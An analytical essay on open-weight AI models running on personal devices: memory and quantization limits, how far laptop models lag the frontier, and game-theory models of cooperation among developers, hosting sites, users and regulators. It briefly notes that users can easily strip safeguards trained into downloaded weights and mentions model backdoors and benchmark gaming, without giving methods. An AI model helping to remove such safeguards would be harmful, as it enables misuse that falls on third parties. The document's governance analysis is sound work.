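# Coordination among AI developers, platforms and users when capable open models run on personal devices

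## How capable models came to run on personal devices

A large language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them. The weights hold what the model learned in training. To answer a question, a computer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights in a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Anyone who has the weights and a machine with enough memory can do this. They can also change the weights by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning.

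Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers and sell access to these closed models. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China publish weights for anyone to download, as Google, Meta and OpenAI do with some of their smaller models. A model with published weights is open-weight, whether or not its training data and code are public. Local use means running such a model on a device the user controls, with no outside service seeing the requests. This has become easy, and according to Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?*, someone who installs a program such as Ollama or LM Studio can have a chatbot running within minutes. The chatbot needs no subscription or internet connection, and nothing typed into it leaves the machine, which is much of the appeal.

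### What a developer can do with a hosted model

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can log every request and notice a customer who has spent a week working on malware. It can use a filter to block certain questions or answers, and it can suspend the customer's account. If somebody finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can patch the system for every user at once. If the model proves dangerous in a way nobody foresaw, the developer can withdraw it.

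All of these powers depend on the server. A downloaded copy sends nothing back and needs no account. Only people who choose to download a corrected version get it, and existing copies keep working after the original file is deleted from a website. Refusals trained into the weights remain in the downloaded copy, but The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily get around them because no one controls access.

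People often run open-weight models locally, but the developer or a third party may also host them. A cloud company that hosts one sees the requests and holds the accounts, so it has most of the powers listed above. The largest open models are normally hosted, because very few people own a device that could hold them.

### Fitting the weights into memory

Whether a model can run on a personal device depends first on whether its weights fit in memory. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 gigabytes. That is too much for Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming graphics card, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 13.5 gigabytes and fits easily.

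Reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4 is called quantization. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the usual methods divide the weights into small blocks, store a scaling factor for each block, and round every weight to the nearest available level. The scaling factors take up space, and some parts of the model stay at higher precision, so real files are somewhat larger than they would be at exactly 4 bits per weight. The last column below gives the sizes Engadget collected, and the two columns before it are calculated.

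| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 4.9 GB |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 17 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 43 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | about 600 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | about 1,400 GB |

A running model also needs working memory for the conversation itself, and this grows with the length of the text.

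Rounding lowers a model's quality a little. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the loss at 1 to 3 points for an ordinary model at 4 bits, on an index where the best laptop models then scored in the forties. Hobbyists have gone further by mixing precisions within a model. One published version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, stores most of its weights at about 2 bits and the most sensitive parts at 8. This version takes up 80.8 gigabytes, and its loss of quality is slightly larger.

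Speed is a separate problem, and it is usually limited by how fast memory can deliver the model's weights, because the processor must read all the weights in use for each token it produces. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, that is about 40 gigabytes per token. Apple's M4 Max chip reads 546 gigabytes a second, which allows at most 13 or 14 tokens a second, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12 in practice. That is fast enough to keep up with a human reader, but very slow for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

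Mixture-of-experts designs relieve this because the device reads only part of the model for each token. The developer divides much of the model into many parts, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time, and on the same M4 Max it produces 40 to 60 tokens a second. All the experts still have to be in memory, because any of them may be needed for the next token.

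A large pool of memory is useful for running models even when it is not the fastest kind. In an ordinary PC, the graphics card has its own fast memory, typically 8 to 32 gigabytes, and a model that spills over into the slower main memory runs much more slowly. In Apple's laptops, the processor and graphics cores share one pool, of up to 128 gigabytes in the MacBook Pro. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for developers, works in a similar way, but it is much slower on larger models. Engadget reports Ollama figures of 38 tokens a second on an 8-billion-parameter model and 4.42 on a 70-billion-parameter one.

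The remaining factor is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Data from Epoch AI, a research institute, give an idea of the effect. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Four months later, DeepSeek released a Qwen model of the same size that it had trained on outputs of its much larger R1. This model scored 62% and needed no more memory than the earlier one.

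A company can distill its own large model or somebody else's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers made much of their progress by distilling Western models, though several of those developers deny it. It also says that Anthropic has recently strengthened its defences against distillation. If the belief is right, the supply of good small models depends partly on how well those defences work.

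The combined effect has been large. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that could run at 5 tokens a second or more on the most expensive MacBook Pro on sale, whose maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes from May 2024 to May 2026. Over that period, the best score rose from 10 to 47 on a single version of the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but an index of this kind can't support that claim, because a score of 40 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The scores also come from full-precision hosted versions of the models, not the compressed copies that run on the laptop. Still, a rise of that size on almost unchanged hardware must have come mostly from better models. For people without such a laptop, the more important result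 is that Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up 15 gigabytes, scored only one point below the top model, which takes up 81.

### What the memory costs

Engadget estimates that an everyday PC with 16 gigabytes of memory can run models of seven or eight billion parameters. Someone who wants to replace a cloud chatbot needs 32 gigabytes of main memory, or a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of its own memory. A 32-gigabyte memory kit alone costs $434, which would pay for almost two years of a $20-a-month subscription to ChatGPT or Claude. The RTX 5090 sold for under $2,500 in mid-2025, and the DGX Spark for $3,999. These prices suit enthusiasts and small businesses, and are far below those of data-centre hardware. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which benchmarked open models of up to 27 billion parameters on three retail Nvidia cards, puts the price of a single H100, the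 chip many AI companies have used, at more than $25,000.

The largest open models need more memory than personal devices have. freeCodeCamp estimates that self-hosting GLM-5, an open model that Z.ai released in February 2026, takes roughly 1,490 gigabytes of memory, and warns readers not to confuse "open" with "accessible". The price of memory therefore limits which models people can run at home, although nobody designed it to. It does little to stop anyone with money and a purpose, because GLM-5's weights are as public as those of an 8-billion-parameter model, and a group that cannot buy the servers can rent them.

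### What laptop-sized models do well and badly

In November 2026, Lasn, a programmer, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook Pro with 36 gigabytes of memory, using 138 checks with answers he had written beforehand. He ran each model with and without its "thinking" mode, in which the model writes private notes before it answers. On routine work, each model decided correctly when to call an outside tool in at least 13 of 14 cases and extracted at least 39 of 40 data fields from ordinary sentences. With thinking off, each wrote 9 or 10 working functions out of 10.

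Results were worse on precise work. The smallest model passed 2 of 6 checks on regular expressions (patterns for searching text) with thinking off and 3 with it on. It answered 7 of 12 arithmetic and logic questions correctly without thinking and 9 with it. Thinking also raised its score on database queries from 5 of 8 to 8. But the largest model wrote all ten functions correctly in 51 seconds with thinking off. With thinking on, it got only five right and took 14 minutes.

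Model size made surprisingly little difference. On the 87 checks that all three models ran with thinking off, a model with a file three times as large passed four more. The two larger models never got to the harder half of the list, because other programs had left only 6 to 11 gigabytes of the laptop's memory free and the system killed the jobs. This is one person's test of one model family, which dates from April and is no longer the best of its size, so it probably understates what a laptop could do by the end of the year, although the memory problem would remain with any model.

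Factual knowledge is the harder weakness to fix. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) compared small open models with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium setting on the overall index and beat it, 55 to 46, on tasks that require a model to take several steps. But on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, it scored −42, against −10 for GPT-5. Storing facts takes parameters, and Artificial Analysis found that extra reasoning could not make up for having fewer of them.

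Models of this size are still improving. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, a ranking from November 2026, places the 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon above the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, with scores of 263 and 254. However, the best small models take a long time to achieve their scores. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists 28.8 minutes per task for that model at its highest setting, running on hosted servers that produce 64 tokens a second. A laptop generating text at half that speed would need about an hour.

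### Two gaps that people confuse

When people say open models are some number of months behind the frontier (the most capable models in existence), they nearly always mean the best open model of any size, which in 2026 has hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. We call this lag the open-model gap. The gap between the frontier and the best model that fits on one consumer graphics card is larger.

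Several groups measured in 2026 how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January on an index combining many benchmarks, compared with about three months in its estimate the previous October. Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two autumn results: a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities for the newer GLM-5.3, and a lag of about 7 months on a test of spatial reasoning about flat-pack furniture.

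Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. This difference would be expected if some open models owe part of their public scores to preparation for the tests. Mozilla, which champions open source, reported in 2026 that the performance gap had narrowed to 3%. Such a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the test, because two models can both score near the top of an easy benchmark even if their abilities differ considerably.

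Sources also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. In July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the newsletter Interconnects estimated that the lag had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that it could widen to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and the new defences against distillation. That projection depends on both measures working.

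The standard estimate for consumer graphics cards dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI calculated that a single top gaming card could run models that matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI added that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks. Its running list of findings on open models has no newer estimate, so claims about 2026 have to rely on scattered comparisons.

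Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index during the year, so only scores from the same version can be compared. In August, Willison (2026) called Qwen 3.8 27B astonishing in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The model had come within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. In November the same model scored 20, though it had not got worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) had moved to version 4.1.1 of the index on August 6, and the November score comes from version 5.0.2, which consists of different and mostly harder tests.

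In April, under one version of the scoring, the best closed model scored 57, the best open model 51 and the best model under 32 billion parameters 42. In November, under another version, Tom's Hardware listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, at 47, and Qwen3.8 27B at 20. In both months, the model that fits on a home machine trailed the frontier by much more than the best open model did.

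Turning those points into months takes some guesswork. Qwen3.5 27B equalled GPT-5 at its medium setting eight months after OpenAI released it, within Epoch AI's old range, although GPT-5 at full effort was stronger. Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 in August, and if CAISI is right that GLM-5.2 resembles GPT-5.2, the lag is again about eight months. Yet Ahmad Osman, in a talk published by AI Engineer, predicted that a single RTX 5090 would not offer the capability of GLM-5.2 until late 2027, and called this conservative. That would put a home user nearly two years behind GPT-5.2. The November scores suggest that a small model can match a large one on a benchmark well before it can do the same work, which would reconcile the two estimates and make eight months closer to a lower bound than to a best guess.

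This lag sets the adaptation period, the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming available to anyone at home. Defenders and lawmakers have roughly that long to prepare for misuse by ordinary users. They have less time to prepare for attackers who can pay for servers, because the gap between frontier and open models is shorter.

### Whether the advantage of large models shrinks

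Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap between rich and poor developers must eventually close. They start from a scaling law, an empirical rule that connects the computation C spent on training to a model's loss L, its average error in predicting the next token:

L(C) = A · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation can get below the constant 1.7, and the small exponent means steeply diminishing returns. The paper then compares a frontier developer with a "meek" one that has a fixed budget of $1,000 a year. Both gain from better chips (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8), so the meek developer's effective computation grows by a factor of about 3.9 a year with no increase in spending. The frontier developer also raises its investment by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so its effective computation grows by a factor of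 about 14.

The frontier developer's lead grows at first and then shrinks, because both developers' losses approach the same floor. The meek developer's distance from that floor falls by about 19% a year and the frontier developer's by about 34%. At these rates, the difference in loss peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was a frontier budget, and by year ten it is less than half its peak. An older scaling law with a smaller exponent moves the peak to about ten years, but the curve keeps the same shape.

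Their second model is more relevant to home users because it concerns running AI models rather than training them. It gives the meek user a fixed budget per token. The price of running an AI model of a given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year, so the user can afford an effectively larger one each year. An AI model ten times larger corresponds to about a hundred times the training computation, because developers increase the training data along with the size. In this model, the user therefore catches up much faster than the meek developer.

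It is doubtful how far this carries over to personal devices. The price trend comes from hosted services, whereas home users are limited by their device's memory, and the MacBook's maximum memory did not increase for three generations of chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that actual benchmark scores converged when they held the price per token fixed. When they instead held the number of parameters fixed, which better reflects the limits of a home computer, the data were inconclusive, and the difference appeared constant or even growing.

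They acknowledge other weak points. The argument assumes that every model learns to predict the same fixed body of human text. Frontier developers now also train heavily by trial and error and on data that models generate, which may teach skills that predicting text would not. A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability, especially in contests such as attack and defence, where a slight edge may decide who wins. And when a task requires many correct steps in a row, the larger model keeps its lead for longer, even in their own calculations. The tests of late 2026 in which small models did worst relative to the frontier mostly involve such tasks.

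If the argument holds, rules that restrict only the computation used in training will not permanently keep frontier capabilities out of private hands. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", the years in which a few large organisations have capabilities that the public lacks and can learn to make them safe. A careful developer would lengthen this window by investing more. But they warn that the window also allows small groups to accumulate power and influence.

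## When cooperation holds and when it fails

The months before a frontier capability reaches home computers are useful only if people prepare, and no single organisation can do all the preparation. One developer may hold back a model while a competitor publishes a similar one, and a file that one hosting site removes may stay up on another. Game theory studies situations like these, in which the result of each player's choice depends on what the others choose. Its models leave out a great deal, but researchers can use them to identify exactly which conditions cooperation needs and then check whether local use meets them.

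Four kinds of player matter here, and each gives something up by cooperating.

| Player | Cooperative choice | What it costs them | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test the model, add safeguards, delay or withhold the weights | Time, money, users lost to rivals | Almost anyone, once the weights are public |
| Hosting sites | Check uploads and remove dangerous files | Staff, traffic, the goodwill of uploaders | Anyone who visits the site |
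| Users | Keep to the law and the licence, leave safeguards in place | Whatever else they wanted the model to do | Often nobody |
| Regulators | Write rules and enforce them | Budget and political support | Courts, the press, the firms concerned |

### The compliance condition

Take a player who has no particular wish to obey a rule and simply compares costs. Obeying costs c. Breaking the rule costs L if somebody notices, which happens with probability q. The expected loss from breaking it is q times L, so the player obeys when

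c ≤ qL

L covers any loss that follows discovery, such as a fine, a closed account or a damaged reputation. Suppose that obeying costs a user $100 in lost convenience. If half of all breaches are discovered (q = 0.5), a loss of $200 is enough to make obedience worthwhile. If only one in a hundred is discovered (q = 0.01), the loss has to be $10,000, fifty times as much. L cannot rise indefinitely, because people have limited assets and legislators are reluctant to ruin anyone over a small offence.

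The same rule can therefore work on developers and fail on users. Publishing weights is a public act, so q is close to 1 for a rule about what a developer may publish, though it is lower for a rule about how carefully they tested the model beforehand. A user who breaks a rule on a laptop at home leaves no trace with the developer, so q may be tiny.

Lowering c also satisfies the condition, and this gets less attention than it deserves. If a model with its safeguards intact does everything an ordinary user wants, c is near zero and almost any q is enough. Most people who use a local chatbot to draft letters are probably in this position. The formula is crude in that it ignores people who obey a rule because they think it is fair and people who would break it whatever the consequences. Fairness alone may not be enough, though. The communities that Elinor Ostrom found managing shared fisheries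 and pastures well could also watch one another.

### One release is enough

Developers can fail to cooperate even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can alone take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants the action to happen only if it would do more good than harm, but their estimates of this contain random errors. The member with the most optimistic estimate therefore decides for the whole group.

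Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, and that each of n developers capable of releasing it has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, and the probability of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single developer makes the mistake, is 5%, the chance of a release is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty. Bostrom and his co-authors derive p from the size of the errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value of the action is one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16%, and the chance of a release with four developers is about 50%.

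The unilateralist's curse is more serious for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing model weights. It also gets worse with time. Perhaps two or three developers could release a capability when it first appears, but that number grows as others catch up.

The assumption that developers judge independently is doubtful. They read the same research, run many of the same safety tests and hire from one another, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all twenty shared one judgement, the chance of a harmful release would be 5% rather than 64%. If they formed four groups of five, each making a single independent judgement, it would be about 19%. The true figure lies between 5% and 64%, but nobody knows where. Shared judgement also means that when the developers are wrong, hardly anybody is left to object.

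The assumption of goodwill, by contrast, makes the formula underestimate the chance of a harmful release, because developers also release models to win customers or undercut a rival. But once one model is public, releasing a comparable one may add little risk, so a developer can reasonably publish a model that it would have been wrong to publish first.

Bostrom and colleagues describe several remedies. Developers can share their evidence, which removes disagreements caused by missing information, though evidence about a dangerous capability may itself be dangerous to share. They can also become more cautious without talking to each other. Before releasing a model, a developer should ask what its value would be if every other developer had examined it and decided not to release it. In one worked example, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, while each of two should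 act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

Voting works better still. With five developers and a 16% error rate, the chance of a harmful release is 58% if each acts alone and about 3% if a majority must agree. But a vote binds only those who accept it, and a developer that plans to release regardless of the outcome can influence the others' decisions without limiting its own. National law can settle the question within one country. The curse returns among countries, since the government with the most favourable view of a release is the one most likely to permit it.

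There are two good objections to giving the unilateralist's curse much weight. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a problem for all agents acting collectively, when an agent who understands the situation can adjust for it. That is fair, and it agrees with the advice about caution, but developers can only adjust if they know roughly how many others are deciding and how their errors are related. Another essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues from history. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that many advances came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted, and they give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that older societies suppressed independent action so strongly that some excess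 was beneficial.

The curse also applies in reverse. If a release needed everybody's consent, the most pessimistic developer would decide, and too few models would come out. The argument therefore supports following the middle of the range of opinion, rather than restriction as such.

### Harms that add up and harms one person can do

How much cooperation is enough depends on the kind of harm. Some harms, such as spam, fake reviews and petty fraud, grow with the share of users who are careless or dishonest, because each offender adds a little to the total. If 99.9% of users behave well, such harm falls to a thousandth of what it would be if nobody did. For these harms, norms, licences and sensible default settings are worth having even though many people ignore them.

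Other harms need only one capable person, for instance someone who releases a destructive computer worm or a pathogen. The risk of these harms depends on the number of people outside the agreement, and their percentage tells us little. Among 10 million users, 99.9% compliance leaves 10,000 who do not comply. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of those has both the skill and the will to cause a disaster with the model's help. Applying the formula for the curse to users instead of developers gives a 63% chance that at least one such person is among them. The chance falls to about 10% at 99.99% compliance and 1% at 99.999%.

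Even this is too hopeful, because it treats the people who refuse to comply as a random sample. A campaign to raise compliance wins over the lazy and indifferent first and those with the worst intentions last, so the people it persuades were probably never going to build a weapon. Voluntary cooperation among users can therefore greatly reduce the first kind of harm but hardly affect the second, which depends on whether the model has the capability and on defences that work no matter who is running it.

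### Games of users, developers and regulators

The compliance condition takes q and L as given, but in practice they depend on whether anyone chooses to enforce the rule. Evolutionary game theory can include this. Its models describe large populations whose members copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating perfectly, and show which behaviour spreads.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model three populations. Users either adopt an AI system or leave it alone. Developers either make it safe, at an extra cost c, or don't, and regulators either enforce the rules or save themselves the expense. A user gains 4 units from a safe system, and gains less or even loses from an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 whenever a user adopts, and pays a fine u if the system is unsafe and the regulator is doing its job. Safe development spreads when

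u · x · z > c

where x is the share of users who adopt and z the share of regulators who enforce. This is the compliance condition again, with x times z in the place of q. In the paper's examples the fine is 1.5 and safety costs 0.5, so x times z has to exceed one third.

In this game, the share of regulators who enforce the rules tends to zero. Regulators receive funding when users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce anything, and enforcement costs money. Those who do nothing therefore always earn more, others copy them, and developers then stop paying for safety, however large the nominal fine. Rewarding regulators for each offender they catch helps for a while. But when every developer complies, regulators have nobody to catch, so they lose the reward and stop enforcing, and unsafe products return. In some of the simulations, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

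Users can break the cycle by adopting only if the regulator has a good reputation. The regulator then loses its funding of 4 if it stops enforcing, so it does better by enforcing as long as enforcement costs less than 4. In the simulations, this conditional trust led to safe products when enforcement cost 0.5 but not when it cost 5.

Users would have to learn about the regulator's record from somebody. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators as a fourth population, who can either investigate at a cost or guess. Their payoffs imply that, when users follow recommendations, investigating is worthwhile if its cost is less than the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the reputation a wrong guess would lose, including the credit a correct one would have earned. If commentators investigate developers directly, an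 unsafe developer finds no customers, so developers do better by being safe even without a fine. This part carries over quite well to open models, since a reporter can download and test one, but such investigations don't reveal what users do with their copies.

### Tit-for-tat, and trust with occasional checks

People deal with the same developer many times, which gives them another way to keep it honest. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) study a ten-round game in which a user can check the developer's conduct, at a cost, and react to it. They define trust as checking less often.

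A tit-for-tat user adopts in the first round, checks in every round, and stops using the product after finding it unsafe. A trusting user starts the same way but checks only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row. A distrustful user instead checks less often after three unsafe rounds. The remaining users either always adopt or never adopt. The table gives the payoff per round, calculated from the paper's formulas with a benefit of 4 to each side, a safety cost of 0.5, a fine of 0.1 and a checking cost of 0.5.

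| User's strategy | User, if product is safe | User, if unsafe | Developer, if safe | Developer, if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Trust, with occasional checks | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Distrust, with occasional checks | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

If all users are uncritical, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one (3.90 against 3.50) because the fine is smaller than the saving. With a user who checks, the unsafe developer makes one sale and loses the other nine. On these figures, and if nobody refuses outright, safe development earns more once about 11% of users check.

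But checking has a cost, and users who never check get the same safe product without it. When most developers are safe, more users adopt without checking, until developers gain more by being unsafe again. With a checking cost of 0.5, the simulated populations cycled in this way. When the cost was low, developers became fully safe and stayed so. At a cost of 1, developers turned unsafe and users gave up on the technology. Occasional checking helps because it keeps some users vigilant at about half the cost of tit-for-tat.

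Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe development requires both a fine larger than the cost of safety and checking that users can afford. But their own simulations suggest that each can partly make up for the other, since developers kept building safely under a fine only a fifth of the cost of safety when checking was cheap. In another version, where players learned by trial and error instead of by copying, safe development survived at higher checking costs because some users kept experimenting with strategies that the rest had dropped.

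### What fails in local use

In all of these games, an unsafe product hurts the person who uses it, so users check for safety and leave unsafe developers. This assumption is realistic for some dangers of local models, such as a hidden backdoor or bad medical advice, and open weights make checking easier because outside experts can examine the model. Misuse, however, harms someone other than the user. A fraudster gains from a model that refuses nothing, so the user's payoff from an unsafe model, which is negative in the table, becomes positive, and the fraudster rewards the unsafe developer by choosing its model. Most other users neither gain nor lose.

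The second assumption is that players can see what the others did. Tit-for-tat, for example, requires each player to respond to the other's last move. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot see what a user does with them, and could not respond by withdrawing access, because the user's copy would keep working.

Repetition is also weaker. If the game has one round instead of ten, an unsafe developer earns 3.90 from every user who adopts, vigilant or not, and only a fine above the cost of safety makes any difference. A download is close to a one-round game, although developers also want people to download their next model. A company that plans to be around for years has a reputation to protect, unlike an anonymous person who uploads a modified version.

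So the models of cooperation suggest that developers, regulators and the public can cooperate over what gets released, because conduct there is visible and the same parties meet repeatedly. They give almost no reason to expect private misuse to correct itself.

### Language models as players

Some researchers have replaced the equations with language models that play the roles. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran the three-player game with GPT-4o and, separately, with Mistral Large. One copy of the model played the user, another the developer and a third the regulator. They played either one round or ten and did not communicate with each other. Each prompt described the game and its payoffs.

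The models trusted less and broke rules more than the theory predicts, and Mistral Large's choices were more pessimistic than GPT-4o's. The most interesting disagreement concerns conditional trust, which restores cooperation in the equations. It led to trust, enforcement and safe development in GPT-4o's one-round games but to little trust in Mistral Large's, and Buscemi and colleagues conclude overall that it may make cooperation worse. If the result depends on which model is used, we learn at least as much about the models as about regulation. The researchers also suggest that GPT-4o may have been repeating attitudes to AI from its training data. Both models are very old by the standards of late 2026.

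*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race in which companies choose each round between safe development, which advances them by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advances them by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and each unsafe choice adds to the risk that the company loses everything at the end. Frontier models followed more extreme policies in this race than people, who varied more. A simulation without that variety is a poor guide to open models because a rare exception can determine the outcome. The race also puts the risk on the company that takes it, while the harm from a bad open release falls mostly on others.

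### How open to be

Besides choosing between safe and unsafe options, developers choose how much to publish, and their commercial position strongly affects this choice. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a firm that can gain from outside improvements if it publishes its model. The firm's decision depends mainly on how far it is ahead of the best open alternative. A firm with a small lead has little to lose by publishing, while one with a large lead prefers to stay closed and may even want to make the open-source community less efficient so that open rivals improve more slowly.

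Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, add a regulator who wants openness, as the EU does when it exempts open-source models from some duties. The developer picks a level of openness ω between 0 and 1, and a second firm then fine-tunes the model, raising its performance from a₀ to a₁. In slightly simplified notation, the developer's profit is

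(gω + s(1 − ω)) · a₁ − a₀ω − k · a₁(1 − ω) − P

The first term is income, which consists of a reputational gain g to the extent that the model is open and a share s of the revenue to the extent that it is closed. The second term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model. The third is the cost of running it for customers, which open release passes on to users. The penalty P applies only if ω falls below the regulator's threshold.

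Because the penalty disappears at the threshold, a developer may open its model only as far as the rule requires. It does so when the profit it gives up is no more than P, which is the compliance condition with q equal to 1. As a₀ rises, closed release becomes more attractive, since a strong model earns money without anyone else improving it. This fits Google's practice of publishing weaker models and keeping its strongest closed. A model's performance therefore determines whether the regulator can change the developer's decision by raising the penalty or moving the threshold.

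The formula does not account for misuse. Developers that are ahead have a commercial reason to keep their models closed, which also keeps the most capable models off home computers, but this lasts only while they are ahead. A developer that is behind has a commercial reason to release its model openly, and by the logic of the unilateralist's curse, only one developer has to release a capable model for it to reach personal devices.

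### Who should get a model first

If a model will eventually become public, the remaining question is who gets it first. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) treat this as a game in which a laboratory chooses a release date, and then an attacker and a defender race to exploit or fix software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install.

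Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations before any wider release. By the paper's estimates, if both sides have this model, the attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to have an exploit ready and the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs nearly 12 weeks. Giving both sides a better model speeds up both, but the attacker still finishes first. In the full game, moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender hardly better off.

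An early release to defenders was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs, depending on the pair of successive models. For Mythos Preview with two flaws, the best head start was 168 days. These figures are uncertain because the success rates come from a panel of five expert personas, all played by GPT-5.1, and because the game keeps the attacker a full generation behind for the whole window. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, so that assumption may no longer hold by the end of a 168-day window, which is about five and a half months.

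*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models attackers and defenders who, when denied a model, look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or waiting for a competitor's release. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). An open release raises the group's chance of having the capability by the same amount. With the paper's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, the increase after a year is 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders, so withholding the model would delay the defenders more.

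This is the best argument for open release in the theoretical literature, but it leaves out a third group, the opportunistic misusers whom local use newly empowers. They have almost no other way to get the capability, so a release adds close to 100 points for them. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still stop many of them, which is why Commey finds that removable safeguards can be worth the inconvenience to legitimate users.

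A head start for defenders works only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If deployment is fast (a rate of 2.5 a year) and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If deployment is slow (0.5) and attackers are quick (4), it works 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would not do noticeably better.

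Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, a defender-first window in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages should not be read as probabilities. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, permanent control nearly matched safeguarded release, at 32% against 33%. Control did best where misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find substitutes, and open release did better as independent defenders became more productive.

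The developer's interests may not match any of these rankings. A company that earns money from restricted access may keep a model closed after the security benefit is gone. A company that wants to set an industry standard may release one too early, because others bear the harm from misuse.

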